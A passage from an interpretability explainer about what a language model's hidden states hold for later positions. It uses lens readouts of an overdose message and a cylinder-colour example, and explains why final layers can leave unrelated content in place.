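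Other information in the hidden state is there for use at later positions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a message whose writer had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and reported that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the Jacobian lens gave "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a dose of 1,000 milligrams, it gave "safely" and "safe". These words are unlikely to come next in the sentence, but they are relevant to the reply the model has to write after the message. When the lens was applied to the version of the model without assistant training, it gave words such as "pain" and "now" for both doses. In nostalgebraist's example, the word "plasma" stayed readable at its first occurrence, and it may also have been kept for a later position.

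Attention in each layer reads the states that the previous layer produced, so anything meant for later positions has to be in the state before the last layer runs. After the last layer, only the unembedding matrix reads the state. It is therefore useful for the model to keep other content in the state until near the end, and a token that takes the lead only in the last layers may have been settled earlier. The model need not remove the other content by the end, because training penalises leftover details only if they lower the probability of the correct token. The colour of a cylinder, for example, can remain in the scores of dozens of unlikely words while barely lowering that probability.
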